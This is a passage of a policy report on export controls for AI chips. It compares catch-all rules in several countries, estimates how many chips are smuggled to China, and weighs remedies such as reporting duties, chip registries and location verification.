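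### Rewards, duties and bank-style checks

Whistleblower rewards would pay employees to report violations that their company does not. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give 10% to 30% of a large export-control penalty to the people whose information led to it. For a penalty the size of Bosch's, that would be roughly $3.6 million to $10.9 million. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

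Rewards could help where a company's own staff are involved. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over a scheme to smuggle 74 servers with Blackwell chips to China. Colleagues of such a person may notice something long before their employer is willing to admit it. A private market for this kind of information already exists. In May 2026 Culper Research, a short seller (a firm that profits when a share price falls), quoted a Megaspeed employee as saying that the former chief executive was still in charge. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

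A reward that depends on a penalty is better suited to evidence of completed breaches than to early warning. An employee who reports a suspicious order before it ships may prevent the violation, leaving no penalty to share. Congress could add a fixed payment for tips that stop a shipment, but BIS would have to decide which refused orders were really attempts at diversion.

A duty to report diversion would remove some of the disadvantage a seller faces when it reports and its competitors don't. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Cotton introduced in 2025, would require sellers to notify BIS when they obtain credible information that a chip has gone to a different place or user from the one authorised. It would also require checks on where chips are. In late November, export-control bills from both parties were heading for the annual defence bill, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with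 US trade ban*. Whether a reporting duty became law depended on that bill's final text.

Credible information about an actual diversion will produce fairly few false alarms, but it usually comes after the chips have gone. Gigabyte could trace its server only after Bloomberg had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents, about a year after the shipment. A duty to report suspicious enquiries would give earlier warning but many more false alarms. Suppose that fear of penalties led the two hypothetical server makers to flag 80% of diversions but also 20% of honest orders. Then only 2% of one firm's flags would be correct, and 7% of the flags raised by both firms, compared with 42% before. BIS would learn less from the larger number of reports unless it could filter them well.

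Banks have had such a duty for decades. American banks must identify their customers and the owners behind them, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the Treasury Department, which receives more than four million reports a year from the financial industry. Investigators can search the reports in a database and connect one bank's suspicions with another's. The law protects banks from lawsuits by the customers they report and lets them share suspicions about money laundering with one another. A server maker that warned a competitor about a buyer would have no comparable protection.

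MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes the customer checks in BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres, which adopt part of this model. But if suppliers keep these checks in their own files, BIS cannot compare them until it asks for them. Malaysia's trade minister has a similar difficulty, and on 30 November he urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks with the authorities there. There are only a handful of large server makers, so a shared database for AI chips would be far smaller and easier to search than the one for banks. It would still need rules to protect the commercial information of honest buyers, who could not know what competitors and officials could see about them.

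None of these measures would make BIS act faster on what it already knows. Before BIS listed Megaspeed, Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill to force a decision on blacklisting the company within 30 days. Commerce would have had to restrict Megaspeed or take responsibility for leaving it alone. With a general deadline, officials who had too little evidence might clear a smuggler or list an innocent company just to meet it. A longer deadline, starting once two independent suppliers had reported the same buyer, would reduce that risk and give suppliers some assurance that someone was reading their reports.

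## How do other governments control unlisted inputs?

BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 with the help of the Singapore government, which has no duty to apply American law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but acts against firms that use the city to get round them, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Singapore and most other large trading economies have their own catch-all controls, but nearly all of these cover only unlisted goods intended for weapons. BIS also restricts unlisted goods intended for advanced chip plants, whatever the chips are for.

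| Government | Trigger for an unlisted item | Exporter's duty | Use so far for AI inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Weapons of mass destruction; military use in an embargoed country; parts for illegally exported arms | Apply for a licence if notified; tell the authorities if aware of the use | No well-known case; member states have used national lists for chipmaking tools |
| Japan | Weapons of mass destruction; since October 2025, conventional weapons for specified goods | Judge the use and the user, and apply for a licence if there is a risk | The specified goods include integrated circuits |
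| Malaysia | Weapons of mass destruction | Give 30 days' notice, then get a permit if told to | Directive on AI chips, July 2025 |
| Singapore | Weapons of mass destruction | Get a permit if notified, or if aware or suspicious | Officials have mainly pursued false statements |
| Taiwan | Weapons of mass destruction; named foreign parties | Get a permit | Huawei and SMIC named in June 2025 |
| China | Weapons of mass destruction; terrorism; any risk to national security or interests | Get a licence if notified, or if it knows or should know | Rare-earth measures of October 2025, now suspended |

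### The European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) applies in all 27 member states, but national authorities issue the licences. Its catch-all, Article 4, works mainly through notices like the American "is informed" letters. A German exporter of an unlisted item needs a licence if the German authorities tell it that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or missiles, for "a military end-use" (as quoted in National Law Review) where the buyer's country is under an arms embargo, or for use as parts for arms exported without permission.

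An EU exporter that knows an unlisted item is intended for a restricted use must inform the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. In the United States, an exporter with the same knowledge automatically needs a licence. EU members may pass stricter national laws for exporters that only suspect a restricted use, so firms with the same suspicions can have different duties depending on the member state.

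Whether Article 4 covers AI inputs sent to China depends largely on whether China counts as an embargoed country. The EU's arms embargo on China rests on a political declaration by European leaders in 1989. The regulation counts only arms embargoes imposed by certain formal acts, such as a Council decision or a binding UN resolution, so, read literally, it seems to leave China out. Even if China does count, making chips for phones or commercial AI is not a military use. If the advanced chip plant that wanted the American vacuum valve ordered one from a German company instead, the seller might need no licence under Article 4, even if it knew exactly which etching machine the valve was for.

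Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state control items that are not on the EU's common list, for reasons of public security or human rights. Governments have done this by writing national lists, so they still have to describe each item, such as a valve. The first published collection of these lists, in 2023, contained Dutch and Spanish entries, including some equipment for making chips and quantum computers, according to VATupdate's *The European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists* (2023). The Commission published another collection in July 2026.

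Article 10 lets one member state restrict exports using another's list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes this as a power to impose a requirement, so the other state's list does not apply automatically. If the Netherlands lists a type of deposition machine, a Belgian company can keep exporting a similar machine until the Belgian authorities notify it that a particular sale raises a security or human rights concern. Belgium can then stop the sale without first adding the machine to its own list.

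In April 2025 the European Commission tried to bring national lists closer together with a recommendation under which governments can share draft lists with the Commission and one another and invite comments before adopting them (European Commission, *EU bolsters economic security*, 2025). Leeson (2025), in *The EU Commission Recommends Member States' Data Sharing*, stresses that taking part is voluntary because export controls touch on national security, which remains under member states' control. The recommendation covers planned lists but does not set up a common pool of suspicious enquiries reported by companies, which would be more useful for finding a buyer who approaches sellers in several member states.

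### Japan

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) rewrote its catch-all controls after it emerged, following Russia's invasion of Ukraine, that weapons makers were using Japanese machine tools and electronic components. Exporters already had to judge whether unlisted goods might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. For conventional weapons, the controls usually applied only if METI notified the exporter, unless the destination was under a UN arms embargo. Since 9 October 2025, exporters of certain goods have also had to judge whether those goods might contribute to conventional weapons. METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) names machine tools, integrated circuits, aircraft parts, navigation equipment and inspection equipment.

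In Japan, an exporter needs a licence if it confirms that the goods will be used for conventional weapons, or if the buyer's background or plans give cause for concern. To help exporters judge buyers, the trade ministry, METI, publishes an End User List of foreign organisations it has doubts about. In October 2025 METI extended the list to conventional weapons (METI, 2025), and it grew to 835 organisations in 15 countries and regions, according to MLex's *Japan adds 87 entities to export control list over WMD, arms concerns* (2025). Listing does not ban trade with an organisation, but exporters are expected to check the deal more carefully.

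An exporter selling to one of the 27 countries that METI trusts, including Germany, South Korea and the United States, needs a licence only if METI sends a notice. The government added the power to send these notices mainly to stop buyers from routing goods through friendly countries, according to METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Foreign Exchange* (2025). Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan are not among the 27, so exporters have to judge for themselves whether a sale there needs a licence.

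The new rule matters for AI inputs because it covers integrated circuits too weak for Japan's control list. A Japanese distributor would need a licence to sell such a processor to a Chinese company if it knew the company would put it in attack drones, but not if it knew only that the company planned to train a chatbot. Japan, like Germany, would generally let a valve go to the advanced chip plant, because its catch-all concerns weapons and its separate controls on chipmaking tools cover only listed items.

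### Malaysia

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia became the first country in South-East Asia to prominently use its catch-all control for AI chips. Section 12 of its Strategic Trade Act requires exporters to notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting an unlisted item that they know or suspect will be misused. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry's statement *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) announced that all exports of such chips now needed a permit, including chips that only pass through Malaysia. The ministry said this was meant to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the official list.

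The directive behind the announcement seems narrower than the announcement because section 12 applies only to activities connected with weapons of mass destruction, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). On that reading, a trader in Johor who sells 500 H100s to a Chinese online shop and has no reason to suspect a weapons link need not notify anybody. The directive also seems wider because, unlike the ministry's statement, it does not mention American origin. By November 2026, officials and newspapers were describing a general permit requirement, so a trader would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading. A company that intentionally breaks section 12 faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit, or about $5 million.

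The directive sets performance thresholds for the chips and gives them codes such as 3U090, which closely resembles the American 3A090. Malaysia has therefore written something like a control list inside a catch-all. Traders don't have to work out for themselves which chips the directive covers, but designers can avoid it by keeping their chips below the thresholds.

Malaysia's catch-all control applies to chips leaving the country. Malaysia does not require a licence to import chips or oblige data centres to disclose who uses them, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The newspaper reports that industry sources estimate about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. It also reports that Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some customer checks and caps their Chinese business at 49%. That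 cap is just below the threshold, half of a data centre's capacity, at which BIS now claims its 2023 licence requirement already applied.

On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced plans for a law requiring disclosures from companies that want to build data centres. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that they would disclose their operators, their locations and the number of AI chips they bring in. They would also report their electricity consumption. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that a bill should reach Parliament in 2027.

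Electricity figures are useful because they are hard to fake for long. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 H100s need roughly 1.3 megawatts, plus cooling. If an operator declares 1,000 chips and its site steadily uses 5 megawatts, officials have a reason to ask what else is running. But Johari later said that operators would have to declare only chips subject to US export controls. An operator could then attribute the extra power to slower, exempt chips, and officials would have no figures to check that claim against.

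The ministry also admitted that it did not yet have details of data centres' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted in The Jakarta Post, called this understandable, since most operators had signed confidentiality agreements and some only provide the building. One such landlord is YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, which says it supplies space, power, cooling and network connections in Johor. According to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026), YTL believes the new American rule does not affect such services. A government would need information from both landlords and tenants, because the landlord knows how much power a tenant uses but only the tenant knows who uses the chips.

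### Singapore and Taiwan

The catch-all in Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers weapons of mass destruction, so it is of little help with chips for commercial AI. The authorities have instead relied on the general law against false statements. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the machines. The Megaspeed inquiry, which began the same month, also concerned possible false declarations. The police eventually gave the company's former chief executive a stern warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information, and barred her from returning to Singapore.

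The advantage of this approach over a catch-all is that prosecutors do not have to show that the chips would help to make weapons, or even that the sale needed a Singapore permit. But it depends on somebody having lied. If a reseller honestly tells its supplier that a Chinese company will rent the chips, there is no false statement to prosecute.

Singapore's customs officers also never see most of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore, because the vast majority go straight to their final destination, according to Wong. Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of its chips are used there, according to 2025 figures that The Straits Times cites. The 22% reflects where customers receive their invoices. A Singapore company can buy servers in Taiwan and have them delivered to Malaysia, and the Singapore authorities may learn about it only if somebody complains.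 Even for goods that do pass through Singapore, enforcement has been "relatively inconsistent", according to a partner at the accounting firm PwC in The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*.

Taiwan's manufacturers ship many of the world's AI servers, so its customs records cover much of the trade. Taiwan has a similar catch-all control for weapons of mass destruction, and it publishes a list of foreign organisations to which Taiwanese firms may not ship strategic goods without a permit. In June 2025 it added 601 organisations, including Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The list helps sellers in the same way as the American Entity List, but it doesn't help when the buyer is a new Malaysian company that nobody has listed. The Gigabyte server later found in Shanghai had been sold to a Malaysian customer.

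### China

China's catch-all has the broadest trigger in the table. Under Article 12 of the National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), a Chinese exporter needs a licence for unlisted goods, technology or services if it knows or should know, or if officials have told it, that they may endanger "national security and interests". The article also names weapons of mass destruction and terrorism, but national interests are so broad a ground that officials would rarely need to cite either. Unlike the EAR, the article expressly covers services, so China could restrict computing power that Chinese companies rent to foreigners without a new legal theory.

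On 9 October 2025 the Ministry of Commerce used the catch-all to protect China's lead in rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and some chipmaking materials. Its Notice 62, translated into Japanese as *レアアース関連技術に対する輸出管理実施の決定* (2025), required a licence to export Chinese know-how for mining and refining these metals. The notice also covers unlisted goods and services if the exporter knows a foreign rare-earth mine, refinery or magnet factory will use them. A Chinese company would need a licence to sell ordinary pumps to an Australian rare-earth refinery, for example. The American rule on valves for advanced chip plants works the same way.

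Another notice that day, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), extended Chinese controls to goods made in other countries. It covers magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets, the blocks of material from which chip plants deposit thin films onto wafers. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export these goods from one foreign country to another if specified Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value, or $4 for a $4,000 motor. The usual American minimum is 25%, which would be $1,000 for the same motor, but the United States has removed the minimum for the chipmaking machines it considers most sensitive.

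The notice also says how the ministry would decide on applications:

- It would in principle refuse exports for military use, for "improving potential military capabilities", or to listed foreign parties and subsidiaries in which they hold at least 50%.
- It would decide case by case on goods for logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, for memory chips with 256 or more layers, and for the equipment and materials to make either.
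- It would also decide case by case on goods for research into AI "with potential military uses".

The rules for refusal and case-by-case review overlap, because almost any AI with potential military uses could improve potential military capabilities. The notice does not specify which rule prevails. A company that makes motors for chipmaking machines cannot practically find out whether the chips will train an AI model with military uses, so it would have to ask the ministry and wait. The ministry could approve or delay a foreign chip plant's supplies as relations with the plant's government changed.

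A ministry spokesman presented the measures as a response to diversion and to the American Affiliates Rule, issued ten days earlier, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). The diversion argument has some basis, since armies use these magnets. But within a month China agreed to suspend the controls in return for a suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which suggests that they were mainly a bargaining chip. On 7 November 2025 the ministry suspended both notices for a year, in *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025). The main provisions on foreign-made goods, due to start on 1 December, did not take effect.

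On 9 November 2026, a day before its suspension of new rare earth controls was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the US suspension of that rule, which runs to the same date, as the American side of the deal. The truce does not cover China's earlier rare earth controls, from April 2025. Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls* also lists a 2024 ban on supplying dual-use goods to the US military among the measures that remained in force after the November 2025 suspension.

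### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot fill the gap

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is the main international body for controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its 42 members agree on common control lists, and each then writes the entries into its own law and decides its own licences. Every change to the lists needs consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block it. China, Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan are not members, although some of them copy the lists.

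The members have made one modest agreement about unlisted goods. In 2003 they agreed to require a licence when officials tell an exporter that such goods may be for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo, or a regional embargo that the exporter's government observes. An exporter that already knows of such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The agreement is close to the European rule in Article 4 and has the same limits. It is not legally binding, and it does not cover chips for a commercial AI company.

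A common catch-all for AI inputs would require members to agree on which purpose or buyer to restrict. Adding an item to a list doesn't require this, so governments that disagree about China can still agree on how fast a computer must be to need a licence, and each then decides whom to refuse. The arrangement's founding document also states that it is not directed against any state or group of states, whereas the American rules on chip plants apply by name to a group of countries that includes China.

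Even agreeing on lists has become difficult. Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* links a series of national controls by the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the UK to the difficulty of reaching consensus. Smaller groups of governments now put the same entries on their own lists without waiting for the rest. In its 2025 update, the EU added items that its member states supported but the international bodies had not unanimously agreed on (University of Liège, 2025). The United States, Japan and the Netherlands coordinated their controls on chipmaking tools in 2023, and BIS now exempts goods from countries it trusts to control them.

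These groups have mostly agreed on lists, but they have gone further over Russia. The United States, the EU, Japan and the UK drew up a common list of 50 kinds of goods, identified by customs code, that Russia needs for its weapons. Many are ordinary electronics that are not on any control list. Japan also bans exports to 56 organisations outside Russia and Belarus, 31 of them in China, and has stopped selling Russia goods such as general-purpose chips and video game consoles. The governments could do this because they agreed that Russia's war was wrong and were willing to lose the trade. No comparable agreement exists about Chinese companies that train commercial AI models, and the Dutch government has called American pressure over chipmaking tools unacceptable.

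### Where the differences leave openings

When an advanced chip plant in China cannot get an American valve, it can generally buy a German or Japanese one. This is the simplest gap in the controls, but Germany and Japan would not see it as a loophole, since their laws were never meant to stop chip plants from buying valves.

Rented chips leave a different gap, because they can enter Malaysia lawfully and serve a Chinese customer from there without being exported from Malaysia. Johari said of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary that if it bought chips for its own use in data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it. The American rule of November 2026 now covers large rentals of this kind, but Malaysia has no equivalent. BIS would have to rely on records held by companies that Malaysian law does not require to keep them.

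Investigations also stall when governments wait for one another. Singapore complained in November 2026 that American officials had given it "limited information or assistance" in its 2025 inquiry. Malaysia had not opened an investigation by 10 November, partly because no foreign government had formally asked for one, although the US Commerce Department had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024.

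After BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, the Malaysian Investment Development Authority prepared to advise data centres not to host or serve them. Malaysia was using an American list without changing its own law, much as an EU member can use another member's list. This approach is quick, and operators who want American chips will probably comply. But the advice covers only the names on the list, so a customer that BIS has not yet named can still rent space in Johor. According to The Business Times, ownership of one of the listed Malaysian companies had already passed from Megaspeed to a Cayman Islands holding company by 2026.

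## How much do lists miss, and would broader rules or chip tracking catch it?

A Chinese company that rents chips in Johor under a name no government has listed can get around export controls without breaking them. A company that buys smuggled H100s breaks them. The two need different remedies, and they illustrate only two of the ways in which a control list can fail:

- The list lags behind technology. Nvidia sold the H800 in China for seven months before BIS changed the threshold it had been designed to avoid.
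- Buyers substitute unlisted items, such as an H20 for an H100.
- Small items accumulate. On a rough calculation, 13,700 unlisted H20s could have done DeepSeek's V3 training run as quickly as its 2,048 H800s.
- Services replace goods, as when a customer rents computing power.
- Somebody diverts a listed item to a user or country that BIS has not authorised.

Diversion is a failure of enforcement, not of the list. People in the trade know that an H100 needs a licence for China, and smugglers get it there by deceiving the seller or with help from the seller's staff. Lowering a threshold would not stop them, and it would extend the controls to more products that they could smuggle in the same way.

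### How large is each gap?

Researchers compare quantities of AI hardware in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by an H100's, so an H20 counts as about 0.15. The table uses the Institute for Progress's projection for rented chips and two estimates from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

| Route to computing power | H100-equivalents | Period |
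|---|---|---|
| H20s that China imported lawfully | About 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | To the end of 2025 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1 million (range 680,000 to 1.46 million) | End of 2026, projected |

The table's figures cover different periods, and the unit understates the H20 because it ignores memory speed. Even so, the lawful routes seem to matter at least as much as smuggling. The table omits valves, pumps and optics because they have no common unit, and a plant that lacks one critical part may not be able to use the rest.

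### How many listed chips reach China without permission?

Epoch AI reached its figure of 660,000 in two ways. It first looked at supply, collecting indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then lowered this total to account for false reports and chips that may not have reached China, and raised it to account for undiscovered cases.

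total diversion = confirmed diversion ÷ share of diversion detected

If 130,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases reached China, which is roughly what Epoch AI's median implies, the total diverted would be 520,000 if investigators detect 25% of diversion, 1.3 million if they detect 10%, and about 160,000 if they detect 80%. Epoch AI chose 25% as its median partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. Its main text gives a plausible range of 10–80%, but a note gives 10–60%.

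Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. In the other, Megaspeed imported 50,000 more processors than Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the Megaspeed chips reached China.

The other method starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied an estimated 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 by 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass vendors. Adding a similar calculation for 2025 gives a total of about 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the supply-side method. The two methods roughly agree, but some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence, and both ranges are very wide.

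Earlier estimates are not much of an independent check either. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Its researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, but described the stock figures in them as patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk's analyst built on the CNAS figure to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its market estimate.

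Customs data provides a check that doesn't depend on vendors or indictments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling, but two countries' customs records often disagree for innocent reasons. For instance, one may record where goods were made and the other where they were sent.

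Documented cases give a much lower minimum. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and says the true volume is almost certainly higher.

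Nvidia calls the diversion that officials and journalists have found "insignificant", according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. This is hard to reconcile with even Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000, which would be about a fifth of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Nvidia could fairly reply that no court has tested the largest cases.

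All these estimates also leave out another kind of diversion. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), mentions the allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million of its own chips from TSMC through front companies. Counts of smuggled Nvidia products do not include them.

### What have investigators achieved?

In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six investigations into the smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. They also claimed that monetary penalties had increased eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The penalty figure covers all export control cases, and one or two large settlements can dominate such a total, so it is weak evidence about chips.

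In the Supermicro indictment of March 2026, the government alleged that $2.5 billion of servers were diverted but explicitly traced only $510 million worth to China, according to Epoch AI. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports that a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. On the day the department announced that case, President Trump signalled that he would allow licensed sales of the H200 to China (Arnold & Porter, *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, 2025).

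Sellers' own checks have stopped some orders before shipment. Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026) describes an order for 750 servers by a man who claimed to represent a Thai company. He signed certifications that the servers were not for China and paid more than $20 million. The sale fell through because the chip manufacturer could not verify that the servers had a real user in Thailand. Three months later, prosecutors allege, he tried again through a second Thai company, and that order failed too. The FBI arrested the first of three defendants almost two years after that.

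Prosecutions therefore come too late to stop the chips in question, although they may deter others. If the known cases are typical, a few large networks move most of the smuggled hardware, so catching one could noticeably reduce smuggling. But large networks are also the easiest to find, so the known cases may not be typical.

### Which remedies reach which failures?

The table shows how far each of the main proposals would address the five failures. "Partly" means the proposal works only with information that someone else would have to supply.

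| Remedy | Lag | Substitution | Accumulation | Services | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower thresholds | Yes, until the next redesign | Partly; buyers move to the next item down | Partly; they need more chips | No | No |
| Wider catch-alls | Yes, if the seller knows the use | Yes, if the seller knows the use | Partly; each seller sees only its own orders | Partly; the November 2026 rule covers large rentals | No, if the buyer lies convincingly |
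| Chip registry | No | No | Partly; it can show who holds many small lots | Partly; it shows who owns rentable chips | Partly; somebody must notice a missing chip |
| Location checks | No | No | No | No | Yes, for chips that answer |
| Data-centre inspection | No | Partly; inspectors can see unlisted chips | Yes, within one site | Partly; they need customer records | Yes, at known sites |
| Financial intelligence | No | No | Partly; payments can link small orders | Partly; payments can identify a tenant | Partly; payments can reveal the real buyer |

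No remedy works against everything, and chip tracking helps least where lists are weakest, which is when buyers switch to unlisted chips. A registry of H100s doesn't show that a customer has switched to H20s unless the government adds H20s to it, which amounts to writing another list.

### What tracking could do now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. Export controls and physical inspection are deployable now. A chip registry and software checks on location are near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Tamper-resistant counting of a chip's operations still needs 18 months to four years of development, and then about four more years before enough chips have the feature. If companies began now, enough chips would have it between 2032 and 2034.

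A registry would give each advanced chip a unique identifier and record its owner and location from manufacture to disposal. This is practical because few factories make such chips. A registry would have shown whether the 50,000 processors missing from Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's sites were elsewhere or had never been Megaspeed's. But it depends on owners reporting honestly each time they move or sell a chip, and someone would have to register the chips already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to specific companies. Chinese owners hold another 1.1 million, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

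Location checks could replace some of that trust. In the most promising version, a server at a known place sends a question to the chip, which answers with a cryptographic signature that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 2 milliseconds from a chip that is meant to be in Johor, the chip is at most about 300 km away.

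maximum distance = 300,000 km/s × 0.002 s ÷ 2 = 300 km

A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to respond. A fast response is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little because network congestion can also cause delays. A chip that smugglers have disconnected does not respond at all.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software version of location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It recommends combining the checks with a registry, since the checker needs to know where each chip is supposed to be. The weak point is the secret key used to make the signature. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract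 its key. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences and report up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

Supporters accept that software checks can be fooled. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that they would still be a cheap deterrent, particularly for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. Deterrence is a reasonable standard for a control meant to raise smugglers' costs, but it is less reassuring if a government or a company as capable as Huawei is helping the smuggler.

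Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which identifies its chips and locates them for Commerce Department audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, and promised to visit customers' sites after delivery (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million. The share may be higher where smuggling is most likely, but Nvidia has given no timetable. Nvidia had previously let most customers decide whether to take part, and it did not automatically receive location data from all who did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

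A chip's location does not show who is using it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) therefore separates checks on location, user and use. A chip rented to a Chinese company passes every location check if it stays in Johor. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic, and Ansari cites tests in which it was 95% accurate. Nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

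Inspectors can check who is using chips and for what, as well as where the chips are, if they know where to go and the host country lets them in. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for renting out 758 H100s, which draw about 1 megawatt and could fit in an ordinary office building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the amount of computing that matters shrinks. They studied international agreements whose members declare their chips and admit inspectors. American controls on China have no such cooperation, so hidden chips are harder to find.

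Inspectors can also be deceived. In the $160 million case, prosecutors accuse one defendant of helping to stage sham inspections. Payments are harder to fake, because somebody has to supply the money. The Texas company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. A bank that saw these transfers, and knew that the company sold restricted servers supposedly for use outside China, would have had grounds for a report. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include financial intelligence, while seven include a chip location registry. Banks already have a duty to report, whereas a registry would have to be built from nothing. However, many honest electronics firms also receive large sums from China, so banks would have many transfers to check.

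### The chip-security bills

The Chip Security Act has become more flexible since 2025. An early draft, published by the House Rules Committee, required every covered chip to have a location verification mechanism before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a less strict version 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require location technology or a remote off-switch, accepted some existing business practices as security mechanisms, and let Commerce waive parts of the law to protect American competitiveness.

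The version that negotiators have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill would make Commerce require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland. Infobae reports that companies could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip. Sworn statements would add little, because the buyer in the Thai case signed false certifications twice. Signals are the hardest option to evade and, according to a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also the cheapest. None of the options would disable a chip that turns up in China. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsors the bill, plans to propose that next year, by requiring each chip to verify a licence before it runs.

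The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this, but its November announcement makes the technical objection hard to maintain.

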